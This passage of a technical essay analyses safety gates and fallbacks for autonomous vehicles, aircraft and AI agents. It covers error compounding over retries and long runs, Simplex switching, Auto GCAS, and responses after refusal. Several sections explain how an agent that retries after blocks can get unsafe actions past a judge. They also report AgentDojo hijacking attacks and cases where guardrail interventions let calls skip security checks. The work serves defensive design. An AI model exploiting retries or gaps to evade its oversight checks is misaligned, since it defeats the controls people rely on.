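Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested the full system on 60,000 synthetic cases, and it wrongly allowed none. Without the component that applies the rules in force at the time of the request, it wrongly allowed 6.7%. The test included cases in which the rules changed over time, so the result confirms that the component works, but it does not show how often such cases occur in practice.

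A second test gives an example of evidence for loosening a check. Two people independently judged 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian regulations and agreed on every one. They would have allowed 80. The gate sent 30 of those 80 to human review and made no other errors, so it matched the human judgments on 120 cases. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, matched them on 146 and also allowed nothing that the people would have stopped. The gate's errors were all of the kind that makes a check stale. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues propose to correct them with more specific rules for low-risk cases, while leaving every prohibition in place.

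Replay shows which decisions would change but not which version is right, so someone still has to find out whether each newly allowed action would have been safe. Past approvals also need checking after a change. Zabolotnii ties each human approval to the versions of the rules, the context and the action that the reviewer saw, and cancels it if any of them changes. In 18 written scenarios, a variant that kept old approvals and checks after such changes handled only 13 correctly.

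Loosening a threshold requires more evidence than tightening it. On the same cases, a stricter threshold can only reduce false approvals, so an automatic system can apply one immediately and risk only extra blocks. A looser threshold needs new evidence, which can be slow to collect. A company that finds one violation a week would take more than a year to collect the 59 it needs to be 95% sure that the miss rate is at most 5%, and by then the oldest violations might no longer represent current conditions.

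## Why a small error rate grows with retries and long runs

A calibrated error rate describes one decision about one proposed action. Premise 4 is that this rate still holds when the proposer tries again after a block, and when the system makes thousands of decisions in a row. In general, it doesn't hold in either case, even if conditions never change.

### Trying again after a block

Suppose a gate approves 5% of unsafe actions, and a planner has ten ideas, all unsafe. The planner submits them one at a time and carries out the first one that passes. If the gate's errors are independent, it blocks all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so an unsafe action gets through 40% of the time. With 50 ideas, one gets through 92% of the time. Wan and colleagues, who give this example, point out that the planner needs no bad intent. Many agents retry routinely. In *OSGuard* (2026), a guardrail for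 agents that operate a computer gives the agent a reason for each block, and the agent then proposes a revised action from the same state.

The 40% depends on how the gate's errors are related. If the vehicle's planner proposes ten speeds and the gate tests them all against the same distance reading, an overestimated distance affects all ten tests, so retrying may add no risk. At the other extreme, suppose there are 20 ways to word an email that reveals a diagnosis, and the judge misses exactly one. A wording picked at random has a 5% chance of getting through, but an assistant that tries all 20 is certain to find the one the judge misses. However the errors are related, the risk after *k* tries at a false-approval rate of *α* is at most *kα*, capped at 100%.

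| Tries | Errors always coincide | Errors independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 19% | 20% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

Engineers who don't know how the errors are related can plan for the worst case by capping the number of tries and dividing the target error rate by that cap. To keep the total at 5% over ten tries, they would calibrate each decision to 0.5%, which takes at least 199 known violations instead of 19. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guardrail that makes a block permanent and alerts a person after a set number of failed revisions. Such a cap does little if the agent can restart the count by opening a new task.

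### Retrying until something passes

When a system keeps drawing new candidates until one passes, the share of wrong ones among those it carries out depends on the proposer as well as the gate. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives this share as

*q* = P(wrong and approved) / P(approved).

Suppose the gate approves 90% of right candidates and 5% of wrong ones. If half the candidates are right, the share of approved candidates that are wrong, *q*, is 0.025/0.475, or about 5%. If only a tenth are right, *q* is 33%, and if one in a hundred is right, it is 85%. When steps are independent, the chance of at least one wrong step in a chain of *n* is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so even when half the candidates are right, 42% of ten-step tasks contain at least one wrong step.

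Extra tries therefore eventually stop helping. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that a verifier's false approvals lower the success rate by at most the number of tries times the false-approval rate. If the proposer is right 10% of the time, five tries yield a correct approved answer 34% of the time, against 38% with no false approvals. With 50 tries, the figures are 67% and 99%. More tries cannot raise the success rate above 67%, because a third of the answers the verifier approves are wrong.

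*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) recorded false approvals in a real system of this kind. Two small models, Ornith and Gemma, worked on 72 tasks and stopped retrying a task once an answer passed a set of public checks. Separate tests later showed that 25 of Ornith's 69 approved answers and 11 of Gemma's 62 were wrong. All 95 rejected answers were also wrong, so the checks had approved 39% of Ornith's wrong answers and 16% of Gemma's. An error rate measured with one model may not apply to another, even when the checks stay the same.

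Running the check several times on one candidate, rather than drawing new candidates, can reduce errors. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, considers a randomised checker that is wrong at most a third of the time on any candidate. If *N* runs on the same candidate are independent, their majority verdict is wrong with probability at most *e*^(−*N*/18), so 55 runs bring the error below 5%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out that repeated calls to a language-model judge on one candidate are not independent, so this bound rarely applies to such judges.

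### Certifying a set of actions

Wan and colleagues fix the problem of retries by changing what the verifier certifies. The verifier computes a set of approved actions without relying on the proposer, and engineers bound the probability that this set contains any unsafe action, rather than the error rate for each proposal. The preprint calls this condition setwise soundness.

The theorem states that, in the worst case over all proposers, the probability that the system carries out an unsafe proposal equals the probability that the approved set contains an unsafe action. Setwise soundness, which limits the second probability, is therefore necessary and sufficient for a bound on the first that holds whatever the proposer does.

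The system can carry out an unsafe action only if the approved set contains one. The probability of an unsafe action is therefore at most the probability that the set contains one, whatever the proposer does. A proposer with access to the true state and the approved set reaches this bound by proposing an unsafe action whenever the set contains one, since the gate lets through any action in the set.

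In the vehicle example, suppose the sensor has a 1% probability of overestimating the distance to the obstacle by more than 3 m. At a reading of 18 m, the gate approves every speed up to 10 m/s, since all of them are safe if the obstacle is at least 15 m away. An approved speed can be unsafe only if the overestimate is more than 3 m, so the risk stays at 1% even if the planner tries a thousand speeds against that one reading. If the gate instead took a new reading for each proposal and accepted the first speed that passed, every retry would add another chance of an error that large.

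In the preprint's example of selection inflation, each of ten actions has a 5% chance of wrongly entering the set, so the set contains at least one wrongly admitted action 40% of the time. The 5% figure is correct for each action, but the relevant error rate is that of the whole set. Earlier run-time assurance mostly avoided this problem because it considered one controller that issued one command at a time. Barrier-function filters also avoid it if they know the true state, because their inequality defines the whole set of permitted commands.

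A judge that scores free text against a cut-off implicitly approves every possible message that would score below it, and those messages almost certainly include a private email. The probability that the approved set is faulty is therefore close to 1, so under the theorem no useful guarantee can cover every proposer. The company could let the assistant choose only from 200 templates that people have checked, a set someone can certify, or accept a guarantee limited to the proposer it tested.

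The bound allows for a planner that has access to the true state and uses it to pick the worst approved action. No real planner does this, so the bound may greatly overstate the risk from an ordinary one. But the bound is meant to let engineers replace the planner without repeating the safety argument, which they could not do if it relied on how a particular planner behaves.

Setwise soundness is one of the conditions that together suffice for safety, but safety does not require it. For example, wrongly including 12 m/s in the approved set does no harm if the planner never proposes more than 8 m/s. Wan and colleagues therefore call only the bound on approved unsafe actions necessary.

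### Dividing a risk budget over a run

Long runs raise the risk even if the proposer never retries. With a 0.1% chance of an unsafe action at each step, the chance of at least one in 1,000 independent steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the steps are not independent, the chance depends on how the errors are related and can be anywhere from 0.1%, if the same rare fault causes them all, to 100%.

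The risk rises with the number of steps that offer a chance to fail. In Ray's formula, a run of *H* independent steps goes wrong with probability 1 − (1 − *qβ*)ᴴ, where *q* is the share of proposed actions that are violations and *β* is the gate's false-approval rate. If 1% of an assistant's proposals are violations and the gate approves 5% of those, the risk is 1% over 20 steps and 39% over 1,000.

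The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted risk by the number of steps. If each of *H* steps has a risk of at most *δ*/*H*, the run has a risk of at most *δ*, whether or not the errors are independent. Ray checked this in a simulation of 20-step runs, where a 5% target produced an actual rate of 4.9%. But the method becomes expensive for long runs, as Ray's formulas for calibration and for the simulated judge show:

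| Steps in the run | False-approval target per step | Known violations needed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 399 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 19,999 | 92% |

Ray also proves that engineers can avoid the division by treating each whole run as one calibration case. A past run counts as a failure at a given cut-off if any of its violations would have scored below that cut-off. A 5% target then requires at least 19 past runs, however long the runs are. But whole past runs must be representative of whole future runs, which is a stronger assumption than the one about single violations.

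An open-ended run has no last step, so engineers cannot divide the error budget *δ* equally. Khosravi and Huo give the *j*-th period of operation a share of 6*δ*/(π²*j*²) and divide that share among their candidate cut-offs. The shares add up to *δ* because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. With a 5% budget, the first period gets 3% and the tenth gets 0.03%, so safety becomes steadily harder to prove.

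A different approach is to prove a single bound on the chance of a false alarm over the entire run. Ville's inequality, which also underlies Khosravi and Huo's bets, makes this possible for some tests. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies it to a monitor that multiplies together evidence against a learned barrier function as the system runs. If the monitor raises an alarm only when the product reaches 20, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how long it runs. A monitor that ran an independent 5% test at each of 100 steps would almost certainly raise at least one. The 5% bound covers only false alarms, so a monitor can meet it and still react too late to a real failure.

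### Keeping chance out of the approval step

Wan and colleagues combine these ideas in a ledger for a gate that works with a set of possible states. The risk of a safety violation over a run of *T* steps is at most

Γ + *ε*₁ + … + *ε*ₜ + *η*, with *t* = *T*.

Γ is the probability that the set of possible states excludes the true state at some point in the run. Each *ε* is the probability that the approval step at that moment allows an action that is unsafe in at least one possible state, and *η* is the residual risk of the design-time certificate.

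The estimation risk counts once toward the total, but the approval risk is added at every step. With Γ at 1% and *η* at 0.1%, an approval step that errs with probability 0.01% adds 10% over 1,000 steps, bringing the total to 11.1%. If the approval step is instead a fixed calculation that can never admit an action unsafe in a possible state, every *ε* is zero and the total is 1.1%. One such calculation is the check "continue only if the shortest possible distance is at least 15 m". Engineers establish once, at design time, that it never approves an unsafe action.

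For this reason the preprint recommends that only state estimation involve chance. Statistical tools can bound estimation errors, whereas a statistical test of each proposed action adds risk at every step, and retries increase that risk further. Switching off a language model's randomness is not enough, because a repeatable score can still be wrong.

Γ can also require a wider margin over a long run. A sensor's mounting error stays the same throughout the run, so one bound on it covers every step, but random noise that changes with each reading needs a wider margin. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 m, a margin of 4.7 m leaves a 1% risk that a single reading is too long by more than the margin. Keeping that risk at 1% across 1,000 readings takes a margin of 8.5 m. This is much less of a burden than the equivalent change in the email judge's target, because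 large errors are so rare under a normal distribution, but it relies on that distribution being accurate for errors that occur only once in 100,000 readings.

The bound on Γ must also hold for every proposer, since the proposer's actions determine which states the system visits. A physical limit on sensor error meets this requirement, but an error rate measured on recorded runs with one planner is not enough by itself, because a new planner may drive where the sensor performs worse.

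### How many clean trials a long run needs

Suppose engineers want to be 95% sure that a run of 1,000 steps has at most a 1% chance of an unsafe action. If the steps are independent and equally risky, the risk per step must be at most about 0.001%, and showing this takes roughly 300,000 tested steps without a failure. Testing complete runs takes about the same number of steps, because the engineers need 299 runs without an unsafe action. Whole runs are better evidence because they require no assumption about how the errors within a run are related.

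When harm requires several successes in sequence, testers can study each stage separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests for dangerous capabilities in AI agents, where a task such as setting up the agent's own infrastructure has several milestones. Testers start the agent from a prepared state before each milestone. If the agent fails every time, the paper calls the record a clean sheet and calculates how many later attempts it can cover.

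The effect of retries depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. Under a full reset, a failure sends the agent back to the beginning, so it needs four successes in a row to pass four milestones. Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, so it needs only four successes in total. In the table, *p* is the probability of passing a milestone in one attempt, which is small and the same for every milestone, and *B* is the total number of these attempts.

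| | Full reset | Full retention |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate chance of completing the task, when small | *Bp*⁴ | (*Bp*)⁴/24 |
| Attempts covered by ten clean trials per milestone, at 1% risk | 169, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof | 10 |
| Clean trials needed to cover a million attempts, at 0.01% risk | About 1,200 | About 16 million |

The certificates in the last two rows have 97.5% confidence. The figure of 169 comes from counting the positions where four successes in a row can end. There are *B* − 3 of them, so the chance of completion is at most *B* − 3 times the product of the four success probabilities. Forty clean trials, ten per milestone, limit that product to about 0.006%, which allows 166 positions and so a *B* of 169. That record comes from a published 2024 evaluation of two early Gemini models.

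A gate can affect which column applies to an agent. If a block ends the session and undoes its effects, an attacker who needs four approvals has to get them in a row. If the agent continues from where its earlier actions left it, the same error-free test results justify far fewer attempts.

All these figures assume that the agent's chance of success in operation, after any history, is no higher than in the tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how this assumption can fail, and state that the tests do not check it. Suppose every attempt succeeds in the 1% of deployments where a hidden condition holds, and fails in the rest. Tests of two milestones, each from a fresh start, would find a 1% success rate at each, which suggests a 0.01% chance of passing both in two attempts, but the actual chance is 1%. An email judge that missed every private message in one language would produce the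 same pattern.

### How a block changes what happens next

Calibration on recorded actions assumes that the gate does not affect which actions reach it. But a blocked agent usually does something else, which may be better or worse. According to *SafeMCP* (2026), recorded runs are enough to evaluate a guardrail that ends the run, because the actions before the stop are the same either way. A guardrail that lets the agent continue has to be tested live.

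Ray proves that no analysis of ungated runs can determine how much a gate will need to block. The proof uses two agents that each act twice. Without a gate, their logs are identical and the judge gives every action the same score, so a gate that must prevent all violations has to block the first action. After that block, one agent's second action is always harmless and the gate can allow it, but the other's may be a new violation, so the gate has to block that agent again.

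Ray tested the effect by running an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter model through AgentDojo, a benchmark of hijacking attacks, with and without a gate. Each condition had 949 episodes, in which a judge scored every tool call before it ran.

| Gate | Tool calls stopped | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, cut-off 0.7 | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
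| 3-billion-parameter judge, cut-off 0.5 | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The smaller judge's gate prevented most attacks, and the difference is far too large to be chance. The larger judge's gate had no statistically significant effect. The two gates used different cut-offs, so the table doesn't show that the smaller model is the better judge.

Much of the reduction may come from the number of calls the stricter gate blocked. If each attack needed one tool call, a gate that stopped calls at random, at the same rate in each part of the benchmark, would have let through about 14 of the 45 attacks. The judge let fewer through, but in the office-work tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it stopped 85% of the calls and cut the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%.

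Ray then repeated the 389 episodes from the parts of the benchmark where attacks could succeed, and compared each with its gated version. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, and five succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking a call can push an agent into a different attack, and cites the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof.

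That conclusion is too strong for the five, because the model did not always give the same output. Without a gate, the same 389 episodes produced 45 successful attacks in the original experiment but 38 in the repeat, so at least seven episodes changed their outcome. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 22, but separating its effect from the gate's would take several repeats of each episode.

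Other experiments show that a gate affects more than the action it blocks. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a gate with formally specified rules on customer-service tasks. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate, 70.9% when refusals came with feedback, and 68.9% when refusals came without feedback. Only the 68.9% rate differs significantly from the rate without the gate. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) found that in the tested version of a guardrail called AttriGuard, an intervention could change whether a later sensitive call received the usual security check. In that case a block also affects premise 1, because an action may then avoid the gate.

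Designers who know how an agent responds to blocks can block less. Ray gives an invented example with two steps. The first proposal looks suspicious 40% of the time and innocent the rest. It is a violation 80% of the time when it looks suspicious and 20% of the time when it looks innocent. Approving it ends the run, while blocking it leads to a second proposal, which always gets the same low score. The second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first looked suspicious, but only 2% of the time if the first looked innocent.

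The designers want at most a 5% risk of a violation with as few harmless proposals blocked as possible:

| What the gate may use | Harmless proposals blocked per run, on average |
|---|---|
| One threshold for both steps | 1.137 |
| The current score and the step number | 0.863 |
| The full history | 0.551 |

Each figure is for the best rule of its kind, including rules that choose at random between two policies at the start of a run. A gate with one threshold blocks twice as many harmless proposals as one whose threshold depends on the first score, because it must treat a 60% risk and a 2% risk alike. Designers can still fix the better rule in advance, with a stricter threshold after a suspicious proposal than after one that looks harmless. But to set those thresholds for a real agent, they would need to know how it behaves after a block, which they can learn only by running it with the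 gate in place.

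## What happens after an action is refused

Premise 5 is that approved steps and the fallback together make the whole run safe. Refusing an action doesn't stop a moving vehicle, land a drone or complete a half-finished database change. The outcome depends on whether the fallback works from the system's current state, which the gate's earlier approvals helped bring about.

### Safe now and safe from now on

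A gate that checks only whether the vehicle will hit anything before the next check is too weak. Like a gate that checks whether the vehicle has already crashed, it can refuse an action too late to prevent the collision. At 10 m/s with ten checks a second, it approves every step until the obstacle is 1 m away. If the vehicle can only brake, and needs 10 m to stop even when its brakes act immediately, the gate keeps approving steps for 9 m after a collision has become unavoidable.

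Control theorists call the states from which some sequence of commands can keep the system safe forever the viability kernel. Hobbs and colleagues derive it for a vehicle heading straight at a wall. With distance *d*, speed *v* and maximum braking *a*, and no delay, the vehicle is in the kernel if

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

With 7 m left and braking of 5 m/s², the highest speed that satisfies this is about 8.4 m/s.

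A gate has to keep the system in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the prepared fallback can keep it safe. These states are a smaller set than the viability kernel. A vehicle 8 m from the obstacle might be able to swerve round it, which would put it in the kernel, but it will still crash if the only fallback the engineers prepared is braking. Before allowing an action, the gate must check that the system will still be in a recoverable state when the fallback next has a chance to take over. The 15 m rule assumed continuous checking. With ten checks a second, a vehicle that passes at 15.5 m is 14.5 m away at the next check and can no longer stop in time, so the cut-off has to be 16 m.

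Many machines have no simple formula for stopping. Hobbs and colleagues describe a gate that instead simulates the fallback from the predicted state. It approves the action only if the simulated path stays clear of hazards and ends in a backup set, a group of states in which the system can remain indefinitely. Without the second condition, the gate could approve an action whose path stays clear throughout a ten-second simulation but ends a metre from a cliff at full speed. The backup set may be standing still for a car, or circling at a safe height for a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in the air.

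### The Simplex switching rule

The Simplex architecture uses this kind of test to choose between a fast but uncertified advanced controller and a slower, certified safe controller. A decision module checks the state at intervals of length Δ. In the basic rule, it switches to the safe controller if the system could leave the safe region before the next check.

This rule does not say when the advanced controller may take over again, and it leaves no time for the safe controller to start. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, address both problems:

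- While the advanced controller is in charge, the module switches if any possible commands could take the system out of the safe region within 2Δ.
- While the safe controller is in charge, the module switches back only when the system has entered a smaller, "safer" region. From there, no commands can take it out of the safe region within 2Δ.

The rule covers the next two intervals because one may pass before the module next checks the state, and another before the safe controller issues its first command. If the vehicle's top speed is 10 m/s and Δ is 0.1 s, it can travel 2 m in that time, so the module must switch at 17 m instead of 15 m. Since the rule accounts for every possible command, engineers don't need to know how the advanced controller chooses among them.

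The safety proof requires that if the system starts anywhere in the safe region, the safe controller keeps it there forever. The safe region must therefore exclude states where a crash is already unavoidable, even if the drone has not yet hit anything.

Desai and colleagues also require the safe controller to eventually bring the system into the safer region. The system would still be safe without this requirement, but the safe controller, which is slower, might never give up control. If the edges of the two regions are too close together, control switches back and forth, and if they are too far apart, the slower controller flies most of the mission.

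### What SOTER's experiments found

Desai and colleagues tested the software on a drone that patrols a city, mostly in simulation. The advanced controller came from a widely used autopilot, which overshot at high speed and hit obstacles. The drone took 10 seconds to fly between four points with this controller alone, 24 with the safe controller alone and 14 when the software switched between them. Similar modules protected the battery and the route planner, to which the researchers had deliberately added bugs.

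They then simulated 104 hours of flight, about 1,500 km. The advanced controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. Safe controllers took over and averted a possible failure 109 times, but the drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the safe controller soon enough. If the 109 takeovers do not include the crashes, about a quarter of all takeovers came too late.

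The drone crashed about once every three hours, although Desai and colleagues conclude that the design ensures safety. The crashes don't disprove their theorem, because it assumes that the safe controller runs on schedule, and the test computer didn't always run it on schedule. They believe that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent these crashes, but they had not yet tried one. They also assumed accurate state estimates, no wind, and only stationary obstacles, all known in advance.

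### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious F-16 student, uses the same kind of switching, with the pilot acting as the advanced controller. It checks the predicted path of its own recovery against the terrain, which directly tests whether the fallback will still work. The recovery includes a pull of about 5g, according to Edwards AFB, an Air Force test base.

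Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If these recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate would be below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, credited it in 2021 with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft since 2014. These saves are good evidence that the fallback works in service, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them because they don't include cases where an aircraft needed the system and still crashed.

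Hobbs and colleagues list the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The automatic recovery must not start during refuelling or landing, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. A hard pull-up would be dangerous in some of these conditions. The aircraft then has no automatic protection against hitting the ground, but it still has a pilot. A pilotless aircraft would need another fallback.

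Protecting against two hazards at once is harder than protecting against each one separately. An aircraft that pulls up to avoid a hillside may hit another aircraft above it. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) shows that a state can be viable for each of two safety rules but not for both together, because every action that satisfies one eventually breaks the other. The Air Force has developed a combined system for avoiding both the ground and other aircraft. In 2021 the Air Force Research Laboratory said the system was ready except for a suitable data link between aircraft.

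### When stopping is not safe

On an empty test track, a stopped vehicle can stay where it is. On a motorway, suppose an automated car has stopped in its lane, and a driver travelling at 30 m/s comes round a bend and sees it 80 m ahead. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², they will hit the stopped car at about 84 km/h. The automated car's gate may have classed stopping as safe because its model included only the road ahead. Once the model includes traffic from behind, standing in the lane no longer qualifies as a backup set.

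A better fallback is to slow down and pull onto the hard shoulder, but that requires steering, a view of the lane and a shoulder. The gate has to keep all three available while the planner is still driving. Before the car enters roadworks with no shoulder, for example, the gate should check that the fallback could drive to the end of them if the planner failed halfway.

A hovering drone won't hit a building, but it is using up its battery. Desai and colleagues' battery module hands control to a certified landing planner when

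charge − the most the drone could use in 2Δ < charge needed to land from its maximum height.

If landing takes 10% of the battery and the drone can use at most 1% in 2Δ, the switch comes just below 11%. A drone with 20% left that uses 3% a minute can hover for three minutes while people clear the landing site. After that it has to land somewhere, so hovering works as a fallback only while the drone can still switch to another fallback. The paper defines the battery as safe whenever its charge is above zero, but a drone 50 m up with 1% left may be unable to land. The switching rule avoids this by reserving enough charge to land.

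An AI agent can run out of options in the same way. Suppose it has to convert 1,500 customer records to a new format, and the gate allows 1,000 changes a day. When the agent reaches the cap, a third of the records are still in the old format, and the billing program can't read a mixture. The agent can't undo its work that day either, because that would take another 1,000 changes. It gets stuck even though every approved change was within the cap.

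The agent needs a reserve for the same reason as the drone. If the gate sets aside one change to undo each change it approves, the agent can convert at most 500 records a day. The gate should therefore refuse the full job before it starts. A database can avoid the problem by treating the conversion as a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. But it can't recall an email or payment that has already been sent. For those, engineers have to prepare a correction, such as a refund, and check that the gate will allow it.

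Doing nothing after a refusal can look safe only because the model leaves out what stopping affects, such as traffic, a battery or a billing program. Marín and Chaudhary's controller always has a permitted move because stopping counts as one, but leaving a database change unfinished can still cause harm. Stopping is safe when nothing important depends on what happens next, as when an agent has only written a draft.

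### Halting, repairing or gathering evidence

The simplest response to a refusal is to halt and report failure, as Goal-Autopilot did in most of its runs. Halting requires no model of how to finish the task and suits work that can wait. It is a poor choice for a database change running overnight if nobody will read the report until morning.

A second design replaces the refused action with a verified repair. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, apply it to schedules for home batteries, heating and cooling, and power stations. An untrusted model drafts several actions, and a verifier simulates them in order and cuts the draft before the first one that breaks a limit. The remaining actions must also pass a cost test. If *V* is the estimated cost of finishing from a given state and *τ* is a tolerance, the test is

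cost of the draft + *V*(end) ≤ *V*(start) + *τ*|*V*(start)|.

With *V*(start) at 100 and a tolerance of 2%, the total cost can be at most 102, so a draft that costs 30 passes if the estimated remaining cost is 71 but fails if it is 73. The system carries out the longest part of the draft that passes. If no part passes, a trusted solver supplies one action, which the verifier also checks. An error in the cost estimate can waste money but can't cause a violation, because the safety check doesn't use the estimate.

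One language model broke the battery's limits in 98% of episodes when it acted directly, but never did so when this gate checked its actions. An adversary with full knowledge of the gate also failed to cause a violation, although the solver then had to supply every action. On the power-station task, using another model's drafts was almost three times as fast as calling the solver at every step, but costs were 2.1% higher.

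The proof that no violation can occur assumes that the solver can find a safe action in every state the system can reach. This assumption includes much of premise 5. Suppose a house has to run on its battery from six in the evening. A schedule that empties the battery at noon breaks no limit all afternoon, but leaves the solver with no safe action at six. The verifier can prevent this only if its limits include a reserve for the evening. Verified repair also needs a solver, and none exists for tasks such as answering a customer's complaint.

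He and Yu's system instead allows only read-only probes until it has enough evidence to act. In their example, a database has copies on three machines, and one of them, the primary, accepts changes. The primary stops responding. If it has crashed, promoting another machine restores service. But if the primary is healthy and a network fault has cut it off, promoting another machine creates two primaries, which may accept conflicting changes.

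The gate allows the promotion only if it is safe under every modelled explanation that the evidence has not ruled out. Until then, the agent may only look for more evidence, for example through a separate management connection or in the record of which machine is currently the primary. If the ambiguity remains, the system passes the decision to someone else.

He and Yu's pilot study shows why the probes matter. Across 40 cases in which the system ran no probes, a strict verifier blocked every unsafe action, but it also blocked the repair in all 19 incidents that called for one. The full system approved no unsafe action in tests that met its assumptions. However, He and Yu labelled all the test cases themselves and had not yet tested hardware faults across several machines.

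| Response to a refusal | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Halt and report | A state that stays harmless while nobody acts | Someone depends on the unfinished work |
| Verified repair | A trusted solver that has a safe action in every reachable state | Earlier steps have used up what the repair needs |
| Read-only probes | Time, and a probe that can separate the remaining explanations | Harm grows during the search, or the probes share a fault |

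Probing can also do harm. Extra queries may overload a struggling server, and reading a private record may breach a rule. A system can combine the three designs, but it has to stop probing before it is too late for the fallback to work. The vehicle in the Simplex example can keep measuring until it is 17 m from the obstacle, and then it has to brake.

### When the fallback depends on the same sensors

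A gate may refuse to continue because its observations look wrong, then hand control to a fallback that relies on the same observations. In ASTM's aircraft standard, the safety monitor and the recovery functions both get their data from the input manager. The input manager's consistency checks reduce the danger, but an error that passes them, or a fault in the input manager, can affect both the monitor and the recovery functions.

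How much this matters depends on what information the fallback needs. Full braking works without a distance reading, but Auto GCAS needs accurate data on which way is up. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a failed navigation system could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. The designers therefore have the system monitor its supporting equipment and block the recovery if any of it has failed. This prevents a harmful manoeuvre but leaves the aircraft without protection against hitting the ground.

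One fault can disable several instruments at once. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* describes a December 2023 accident in South Korea. The aircraft's combined GPS and inertial navigation system failed in bad weather, and the pilot lost the primary flight and navigation instruments together.

The problem that causes a refusal can also make the fallback less reliable, and ordinary tests can miss this. Suppose a car's fallback is to pull over, which succeeds 99% of the time with a clean camera and 50% of the time with a dirty one. Tests with a clean camera would show the 99% rate. If half of all refusals happen because the camera is dirty, the fallback will succeed only about 75% of the time when the car needs it. Engineers therefore have to test a fallback under the conditions that trigger it.

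A fallback is independent only if no single fault can both cause the refusal and disable the fallback. It needs separate power, guaranteed computing time, and separate sensors, preferably ones that work on different physical principles. SOTER's drone lacked guaranteed computing time when it crashed.

He and Yu group data sources that the same fault could affect into one failure domain. To tolerate one faulty domain, their gate requires two complete sets of evidence with no domain in common. Ten language models reading the same dashboard still provide only one set. A cryptographic signature doesn't help either, because it shows which sensor sent a reading but not whether the reading is right.

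A fallback that needs no sensors is the easiest to make independent, but it may be the crudest. Full braking works even when every camera is blocked, but on a motorway it leaves the car standing in traffic. Pulling onto the shoulder avoids that danger but requires the car to see the lane. Engineers must either fit a second set of sensors for pulling over or keep the car off roads where stopping in the lane is too dangerous.
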